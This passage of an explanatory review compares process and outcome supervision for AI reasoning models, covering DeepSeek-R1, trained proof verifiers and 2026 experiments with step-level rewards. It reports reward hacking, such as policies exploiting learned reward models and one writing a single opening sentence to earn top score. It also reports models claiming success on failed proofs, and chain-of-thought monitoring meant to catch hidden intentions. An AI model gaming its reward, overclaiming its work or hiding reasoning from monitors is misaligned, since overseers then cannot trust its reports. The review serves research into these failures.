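In Leike's terms, a method can have a negative performance tax and a positive development tax. Lightman said that OpenAI recruited mathematics and physics PhD students to label the steps, and that they wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's but slightly better paid. The team collected about a million labels before filtering, which was so expensive that it could run the large experiment only once.

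Davidson and colleagues estimated that training the PRM took about 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, so nearly all of the added cost was labor. They estimated that labeling would take thousands of hours even at five seconds per label. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take only about 1,100 hours, but few people could check a step of competition mathematics that quickly. At 30 seconds per label, the total would be about 6,700 hours.

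In the small-scale experiments, selecting convincing wrong answers for labeling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as sampling solutions evenly, so fewer labels were needed. The team also tried retraining the selection model as labels came in, but the process was unstable and brought no further gain.

Lightman expected the cost to rise with difficulty, because fewer people can judge work at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But step labels have an advantage at that level because they don't require a final answer that a program can check, so people can also use them for proofs.

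Whether the total cost is negative depends on what else the money could have bought. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, extended the idea from process supervision to other techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter replied that if a company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, spending the money on the safety method is still a tax. Lightman and colleagues' large ORM learned from far more solutions than the PRM and still performed worse, which suggests that a moderate increase in outcome data would not have closed the gap. But they did not test what the labeling budget would have achieved if they had spent it on something else, such as a larger model.

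### Would step approval have rejected Move 37?

Kahn also argued that models trained with process supervision would be well aligned but incapable of genius. His example was Move 37, which helped Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player in 2016. The move was so strange that almost all observers took it for an error, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at less than one in ten thousand. Kahn wrote that a human expert giving feedback on each move would almost certainly have marked it as bad.

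The objection is weaker for these mathematics problems because a reader can often check an algebraic step they could not have thought of, whereas the value of a Go move depends on the rest of the game. For one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the generator's attempts reached the correct answer, because it was hard to see which identities would help. The PRM still recognized a correct solution, so step supervision here helped to find unusual ideas among many failures instead of removing them.

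However, the labeling rules contain a version of the limit Kahn describes. A step counted as negative unless it was reasonable and contained only easily verified computations. Read literally, this rule penalizes a correct step that the labeler could not follow. With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, the PRM could usually select one that reached the answer in smaller steps. This is impossible if no sequence of easily checked steps leads to the result.

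Steven Byrnes made the same point with the same example in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), writing about a proposal close to what researchers now call MONA. He accepted that the tax "might be zero or negative right now", because AI systems were not then very good at figuring things out for themselves, but he expected it to become very high for much more capable systems. The MATH results fit his view of the systems of 2023. They provide no evidence about his prediction for more capable ones, since the labelers could follow the mathematics.

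### OpenAI's later position

OpenAI has since moved away from the safety argument it made in 2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that the company now tries not to supervise its models' reasoning at all. If training rewards only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought, and monitors can look for them there. Rewarding approved reasoning could teach the model to write steps that look acceptable.

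In 2023, OpenAI valued step supervision because it would make reasoning follow a process that people endorse. By 2026, it saw that pressure on reasoning as a threat to its main method of monitoring. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less even though it leaves the reasoning unsupervised, partly because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise.

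His account also weakens a later argument for the negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treated OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety. A commenter noted at the time that nothing in OpenAI's documentation showed whether o1 had been trained this way. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users to avoid pressure to supervise it, and has since tried to leave its models' reasoning unsupervised.

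## Reasoning models since 2025: final-answer rewards, then graded proofs

Lightman and colleagues left open whether step labels would help a model trained against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained them without step labels, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

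### Training on final answers alone

The simplest of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model tried. They argue that written solutions often leave out reflection and checking.

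For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, the code was run on test cases. The policy also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

The team used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

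Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about 3.87, so a rare success gets more weight in the update. If all 16 were correct or all 16 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would provide no training signal.

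GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference policy. The team replaced this reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from its starting point over a long run.

This is outcome supervision over the full horizon. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 later in training), and every token in it received the same advantage. A wrong step in a correct answer therefore received as much credit as the later step that corrected it.

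The team tracked progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high school exam with whole-number answers. Accuracy on the 2024 questions rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Each step used 512 answers, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers without anyone marking its reasoning.

Part of this gain comes from using more compute at test time. The policy's answers grew longer during training and more often included checks of earlier work or attempts at another approach. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the later model DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Extra sampling does not close such a gap. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only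 from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The training was also not entirely free of imitation, because DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models and may have picked up some of their reasoning. To test whether the method depended on this, Guo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This gain was much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base's, but the model had not already seen the output of reasoning models.

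### The price of readable reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the team collected R1-Zero reasoning that had led to correct answers, and annotators rewrote it in a conversational, first-person style. A language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked them. The team fine-tuned R1-Zero's base model on thousands of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.

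These changes give a rough idea of how much controlling the form of reasoning reduces capability. In a separate test, the language reward slightly lowered performance. After fine-tuning on the rewritten examples, but before reinforcement learning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. The finished R1 reached 79.8%. But on China's 2024 national high school olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. R1 was also trained further on writing, general questions and safety, so this nine-point gap can't be attributed to readability alone.

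Guo and colleagues warn that the humanlike style may lead users to trust the model too much, because the style reflects choices DeepSeek made. Rewarding how reasoning looks can make the reasoning less informative to overseers.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The team also tried a PRM and gave three reasons for abandoning it. The first was that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. A solution to a school word problem divides into lines of arithmetic, but a long chain of thought contains guesses, checks and abandoned attempts.

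It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct. The team thought automatic labels might not be good enough and human labeling would not scale. PRM800K, the dataset behind the 2023 claim of a negative alignment tax, covers 75,000 solutions, about one seventieth of the number R1-Zero produced in training. In long reasoning, a policy that tries an approach, sees that it fails and starts again may be reasoning well. But the rule Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators would count the failed attempt as a major mistake, because the policy has to undo it to reach the answer.

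A PRM can extend a limited set of human labels to millions of answers, but the team still objects that the policy learns to exploit a learned judge. Developers then have to retrain the judge, which takes more compute and complicates training.

These reasons come from an engineering report, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Guo and colleagues give no scores for the PRM attempt, and they don't compare training with and without step rewards on the same model, questions and amount of computing. A better PRM might have worked, and they say their failures don't rule out producing good reasoning models this way. They also agree that a PRM is good at picking the best of several answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had measured. Finding out whether step rewards help in reinforcement learning would take controlled tests.

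The team also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because a policy can exploit those too. They needed learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer, but used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Their experience supports using checks that a policy can't easily fool, which in 2025 were far easier to build for final answers than for steps.

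### Imitating a model that learned from outcomes

DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B. The team trained one copy directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, code and science. They trained another copy by *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. This copy learned from 800,000 samples that the team had generated with R1, and it had no reinforcement learning of its own.

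| Benchmark | Direct reinforcement learning | Imitation of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The imitation-trained model scored higher than the directly trained model on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the directly trained model's AIME score to 60.0%, still below the imitation-trained model's score with a single answer.

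The smaller model imitated R1 rather than people. R1 had learned much of its reasoning from outcome rewards, and the 800,000 samples passed on what it had learned. The comparison leaves out the compute that R1, a much larger model, had already used to search for good strategies. It therefore doesn't show that imitation can replace outcome training without losing performance, since a developer who avoided outcome training altogether would have no R1 to copy.

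The safety case doesn't carry over either, because if outcome training had taught R1 to reach answers by methods that people would reject, a model trained on its outputs could learn those methods too, and filtered sampling has the same weakness.

To measure how much capability a model loses by imitating people, researchers would also need to train the same 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning that people had written out in full, including their false starts. Guo and colleagues say that models distilled from a strong teacher consistently outperform those trained on human-generated data. That points to a real loss, but this comparison does not isolate it. They also expect that progress beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

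### Correct answers and failed proofs

R1's training data contained about 26,000 mathematics questions. The team left out proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. Testing R1 on proofs therefore shows what a model learns when training never checks its reasoning.

R1 did well enough on the 2025 AIME and a companion exam that a student with the same scores would have qualified for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Students in the olympiad write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and ten other reasoning model versions on the 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release, and later added some newer models. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts graded the proofs, two per problem.

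R1 averaged 2.0 points out of 42. A version of R1 released in May 2025 had the best result, 12.6, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

Some of the errors are consistent with training that rewards final answers. Models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can be enough to find a number but doesn't prove the pattern. Developers ask models to put their final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and the models boxed a short answer even when the problem didn't call for one. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then boxed only the number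 2.

Petrov and colleagues blame such habits on training. This is plausible, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward. The olympiad problems are also harder than those on the AIME, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat under any training method.

One remedy is to reward good proofs, but the models available in early 2025 graded proofs poorly. Even with a grading scheme and a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the experts had given them 0.9. The grades from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it favored proofs by OpenAI's models. A model trained with graders like these could have earned high rewards for bad proofs.

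### Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes DeepSeek's method for training a better grader. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

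The team used these scores to train a *verifier*, a language model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any flaws and gives a score. The verifier's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's. If the expert gives 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.5.

This reward alone does not check the criticisms, so a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so the improvement is partly a rise in the reward the verifier was trained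 on, and independent expert ratings would be stronger evidence.

The verifier's score then became the main reward for the policy that writes proofs. The policy also has to assess its own proof and give it a score. The total reward is

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment),

provided that the answer follows the required format. The quality term multiplies the accuracy of the policy's own score by a rating of its written analysis. If the written analysis earns full marks, the rewards are:

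| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that writes a worthless proof earns some reward if it admits this, but none if it claims the proof is correct. This addresses the behavior that Petrov and colleagues saw, but only where the verifier is right, because the formula rewards agreement with the verifier. If the policy finds a flaw that the verifier misses, it earns 0.88 for lowering its own score to 0.5 and 1.00 for not reporting the flaw.

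The team therefore had to improve the verifier as the policy improved. For each new proof, they sampled many independent analyses and used further samples to check the reported flaws. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw held up, it received a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labeling, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

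Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These results took a lot of computing, because the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds.

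They also qualify DeepSeek's earlier warning about learned judges. Under large-scale reinforcement learning, a learned verifier stayed reliable enough to train a model whose proofs experts accepted. But DeepSeek had to keep retraining the verifier, which Guo and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

### One reward for the whole proof

The verifier checks the reasoning in a proof, but the policy receives a single reward for the whole proof. The training again uses GRPO, and if a proof has nine sound steps and one fatal error, all ten steps get the same low credit. In the small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues, a similar approach, outcome supervision by the large PRM, worked less well than step labels. DeepSeek's method might therefore perform better with rewards for individual steps, although that experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

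The details in the verifier's analysis still help at test time, when the policy revises a proof using a written list of the flaws found in particular steps. In training, though, the reward remains one number.

The reward formula covers only the proof and the self-assessment, so the chain of thought before them is not graded directly. This makes the method compatible with OpenAI's later policy of leaving a model's private reasoning unsupervised. Leaving the reasoning ungraded is less of a limitation for proofs than for agents, because a finished proof has to contain the whole argument.

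Neither result gives a figure for the alignment tax. Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so the natural baseline, a model trained on final-answer rewards, is missing. The nearest alternative is a model that writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program can verify every line. One such system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six IMO problems in 2025. Graded proofs in ordinary language therefore matched formal checking on that contest, though the two systems differed in many other ways.

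### A published recipe from 2026

Ten months later, NVIDIA published a similar method in detail in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its system officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. The reinforcement learning reward largely follows that of DeepSeekMath-V2, scoring each proof as a whole at 0, 0.5 or 1. NVIDIA set the weight on the self-assessment to zero, so the policy earned no reward in training for admitting a flaw. NVIDIA used a more detailed rubric, which lists the milestones of a full solution and awards 0 to 7 points, only to choose among finished proofs.

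Pachocki describes OpenAI's practice in terms of what the company avoids rewarding. One company's training method doesn't establish what others do, but DeepSeek and NVIDIA both moved from checking answers to grading whole proofs, and neither adopted rewards for single steps.

NVIDIA's report contains another comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. Starting from Nemotron 3 Ultra, the team trained one version to imitate about 415,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including proofs, revisions and criticisms of proofs. They trained another with the proof reward on 9,597 problems. They chose problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all equally good or equally bad.

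Each version then wrote, checked and revised its own proofs of 30 test problems. A jury of three models from other companies graded the proofs, with a maximum of 210 points.

| Version | Points from proofs it accepted in the first round | Points after eight rounds, best proof for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 162 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning on graded proofs | 47 | 180 |

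The imitating version led at first, but the reinforcement-learned version finished 15 points ahead. The imitating version used about twice as many tokens per attempt. Moshkov and colleagues then compared the two with roughly equal numbers of tokens for their first attempts, and had the reinforcement-learned version choose the best proofs. Its own proofs earned 135 points, and the imitating version's earned 121. These differences are modest, given one search per version and only 30 problems. The two versions also solved different problems, and combining their attempts worked better than doubling the attempts of either one. As in DeepSeek's experiment, imitation here meant copying another AI system, so the result doesn't measure how much capability is lost by imitating people.

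The report gives clear error rates for model graders. During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted about 1% of those that the outside jury considered wrong, but it rejected 81% of those that the jury considered correct. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgments raised the false acceptance rate to 17%. In this system a false rejection mostly causes delay, since the proof stays available for revision. In reinforcement learning, a grader this strict would withhold full reward from most correct proofs.

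The graders unanimously accepted one proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a false conclusion, and the starting model missed the error in eight further judgments. On the 2026 IMO, both the system's graders and the outside jury estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official score. The whole difference came from two problems that official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, agreement between graders from different companies is weaker evidence than it seems, and a policy trained against one of them could learn errors that the others also miss.

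### Mathematical ability in 2026

The failures of early 2025 are no longer typical of the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, after humans reviewed the grades. It also reported that the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% that year. GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, so exams that require only a final answer no longer separate the leading models. It correctly answered 74% of questions drawn from new research papers.

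Later in the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in tests described in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). Weaker models failed in all 18 of their runs on Problem 3, one of the two problems on which NVIDIA's system earned a single point.

Some models have also become good graders. In a published comparison on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave three models scores within a percentage point of their human-reviewed scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded much more leniently, giving Claude Opus 4.6 66% when the reviewed score was 47%. Developers who train on graded proofs therefore still have to choose the grader carefully.

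These evaluations compare finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't show how much of the progress came from grading proofs. They do show that a model can write excellent proofs and still offer proofs of false statements. In one test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the USAMO, presented a supposed proof in 62% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 28%.

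## Step-level rewards inside reinforcement learning: controlled comparisons

DeepSeek published no scores for its attempt to train with a process reward model (PRM), and Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against theirs. In 2026 several groups ran controlled comparisons, training copies of one model on the same problems and changing only the reward. Their models have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so even the largest are only about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero. The results are therefore better evidence of how step rewards behave than of how much they would matter in a leading model.

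### Partial credit on school word problems

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward. Every run used GRPO for 580 steps on one A100 graphics processor, with five attempts at each problem.

The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps in an attempt that matched a calculation in GSM8K's human-written solution to the problem. Attempts with more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution were penalized. Three more runs mixed the two rewards.

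| Reward in training | Correct answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 0.56 |

Process reward alone beat outcome reward alone by ten points, or about 130 questions, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a different random seed would change it. Palandye and colleagues call the gap indicative but not statistically confirmed.

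The mixture with 10% process reward scored 4.5 points lower than outcome reward alone. The team suspects that the two rewards conflicted during training, although one unlucky run could produce the same result. The small weight also limits the process reward less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When all five attempts reach a wrong answer, only the process reward varies, so the division cancels its weight and the process reward has its full effect.

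Partial credit probably explains much of the ten-point lead. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them under a pure outcome reward. The process reward can still score an attempt with three matching steps out of four above one with none. With 16 attempts per problem, as in DeepSeek's training, all of them would fail only 19% of the time, so a developer with more compute needs partial credit less.

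The process reward is also a single number for the whole attempt, and GRPO applies it equally to every token. The experiment therefore tests the effect of more detailed grading, but not the effect of crediting each step separately.

This reward is close to imitation because it scores the model on matching a reference solution. Suppose four children share three boxes of 12 pencils. The reference solution multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, then divides by 4 to get 9. A model that divides 12 by 4, then multiplies the result by 3, is also correct but matches only one of the two calculations, so it earns 0.5. Part of the lead therefore comes from thousands of human-written solutions, whose steps the outcome-only reward did not use.

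The reasoning itself seems to have become worse. In a sample of 45 questions, the process-only model's reasoning was valid on 10, the outcome-only model's on 18, and the untrained model's on 25. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process-only training produced more valid steps, but these figures show the opposite. The process-only model repeated steps and digressed before returning to the right calculation. Its solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model.

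A gap of eight questions is weak evidence, but it points in the opposite direction from the 2022 result, in which step feedback was associated with fewer wrong steps. In 2022 people read the steps, while this reward checks only the numbers and not the reasoning that connects them, which likely explains the difference.

### Training against a learned PRM

Most problems come without a reference solution, so developers need a process reward model (PRM) that can score steps it has never seen. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two such PRMs as rewards for training three Qwen2.5 policies on the harder problems in MATH.

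One PRM learned from the human step labels in PRM800K, and the other learned from the same solutions without the labels. To train the second PRM, the team wrote a plus sign after each step before a supposed error and a minus sign after the error, then measured the probability that a 14-billion-parameter language model assigned to those signs. The PRM learned to choose the error positions that made the signs most probable. The team built both PRMs on the same language model and used the lowest-reward credit rule from *Stop Summation*.

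The table shows the policies' average scores on three mathematics benchmarks. An asterisk marks a score from the last checkpoint before the policy began to exploit the PRM in at least one run.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 43.2 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| PRM with human labels | 45.8* | no usable result | no usable result |
| PRM with human labels, plus final answers on 10% of problems | 46.5* | no usable result | 47.2* |
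| PRM without labels | 47.3 | 54.3 | 48.6* |
| PRM without labels, plus final answers on 10% of problems | 47.2 | 54.1 | 48.2* |

The PRM trained on human labels raised the smallest policy's score by 2.7 points over final-answer rewards, if training stopped in time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit the same PRM in fewer than 50 iterations. A developer has to measure true performance to know when to stop, for example on problems with known answers. This makes step rewards somewhat less appealing for tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

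The PRM without labels did better, and both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training without any sign of exploiting it. Their final accuracy was 1.7 and 4.1 points higher. But a 14-billion-parameter model had to read every solution, and Gadetsky and colleagues matched the training settings but not the amount of computing. They concede that their PRM may locate errors less accurately than the best supervised ones, and they have not fully explained why it is harder to exploit.

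This result is awkward for the safety argument, because the PRM trained on human judgments broke down fastest. The PRM that gave the largest gains had instead learned which steps another language model rates as plausible. Those gains are real, but they don't show that human approval of steps improves reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied how policies exploit PRMs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME with PRM scores as the only reward. The policy's score from one PRM, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

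To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the team took the trained policy's solutions to new problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average PRM score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after the rewording, but it did not come from correct answers either.

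The other PRM identifies the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the policy received the maximum score of 1.0, but its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote only an opening sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the PRM did not penalize it.

AIME problems are far too hard for such a small model. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on final answers. Such a policy might also have learned little, but its reward would then have stayed near zero, and the developer would have noticed.

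These failures explain why recent methods give the answer check priority over step scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates feedback based on verified answers as the hardest to exploit, and warns that PRMs encourage long, empty steps. *VeriGate* (2026) uses the answer check to control how step scores enter GRPO. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average PRM score separately for correct and wrong solutions. If two wrong solutions score 0.9 and 0.7, they count as +0.1 and −0.1, so fluency no longer raises the scores of wrong solutions as a group. This method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, and in some settings the policy also needed fewer sampled solutions to learn.

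### Step rewards computed from outcomes

A developer can also produce step rewards without human labels or a learned PRM. Suppose a policy has written part of a solution. The developer samples ten continuations from that point, and four reach the correct answer. After the policy writes one more step, seven out of ten new continuations succeed. The estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the step gets a reward of 0.3. If the next step contains a mistake that lowers the estimate to 0.1, it gets a reward of −0.6.

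These rewards sum over a solution to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start. They therefore favor the same solutions as a plain outcome reward and only divide the credit more finely. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such rewards as less open to exploitation than learned PRMs, which makes sense because every estimate is based on checking actual answers.

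*GRPO-VPS* (2026) describes a method that instead tracks how the policy's confidence in the correct answer changes during a solution. Policies trained this way reached higher final accuracy than those trained with ordinary GRPO. They also beat policies trained in the same pipeline with a learned PRM, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their reasoning was up to 34% shorter.

The largest comparison, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave a less favorable result. It covered 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters and used 1,468 GPU-hours. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. To compute the step reward, they cut every solution into six segments and sampled four continuations from each of the five cuts. They compared this reward with outcome-only GRPO in three ways, and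 the results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH.

| What the two methods had in equal amounts | Accuracy with step rewards, relative to outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Training updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The reversal happened because the continuations took up 91% of all the tokens that the step-reward runs generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates and the step-reward method made 50. The step rewards sped up learning per update somewhat, but outcome-only training had nearly twelve times as many updates.

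Versions of the step reward that needed less compute trailed by less. With one continuation per cut, the step reward trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. In a further study with longer solutions and eight runs per method, it trailed by 1.1 points at equal training time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues also tried a simple predictor that estimates the chance of success from the policy's internal activations and needs no continuations. One version finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens, but fitting the predictor increased training time by about a quarter, and at equal time that version trailed by 0.7 points.

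A step reward derived from outcomes can also lower accuracy if its weight is too high. In a separate study, the team gave the step reward a high weight, and accuracy ended 12.4 points below that of outcome-only training, even though the reward still pointed in the right direction by their test. The policy's output had become more random and moved far from the original model's, which is consistent with over-optimization.

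Some evidence favors step-level rewards. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, a 2025 method that estimates the chance of success at every reasoning step from nine continuations, matched a standard algorithm's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO. They tested an adaptation of VinePPO's credit rule, not its full recipe. In their main experiments, they also limited solutions to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the model's initial attempts. Their results are good evidence that developers should account for the drawbacks of step rewards, but weaker evidence that the drawbacks always outweigh the benefits.

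They also found that doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of outcome-only GRPO by 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A step reward's lead of one or two points may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage of step labels to easier credit assignment. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes is harder in principle or whether current algorithms do it badly. They proved that, under certain conditions, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

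In their setting, a policy takes H steps and each step has a true reward. A learner has a fixed set of n attempts, all collected with one policy. It receives the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

Totals still carry information about steps when attempts overlap. If steps A and B together earn 1.0, while A and C earn 0.4, then B is worth 0.6 more than C. The method generalizes this. From a set of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. For any policy, the error in the value that this function predicts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

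constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate functions and C measures how well the data cover the policy's choices. A developer can use half of the attempts to fit the reward function, use the function to fill in step rewards for the other half, and then run any algorithm designed for process supervision. The final policy loses at most a bound of this form on top of the algorithm's own error.

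The coverage term C is the largest factor by which any choice in a given situation is more common under the new policy than in the data. Suppose each attempt in the data has ten steps, and a coin flip picks one of two options at each step. A policy that always takes the first option produces a sequence that appears in only one of every 1,024 attempts on average, so comparing whole sequences would give a factor of 1,024. But each single choice appears in half of the attempts, so C is only 2 if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. The main technical advance was proving that this smaller factor is enough.

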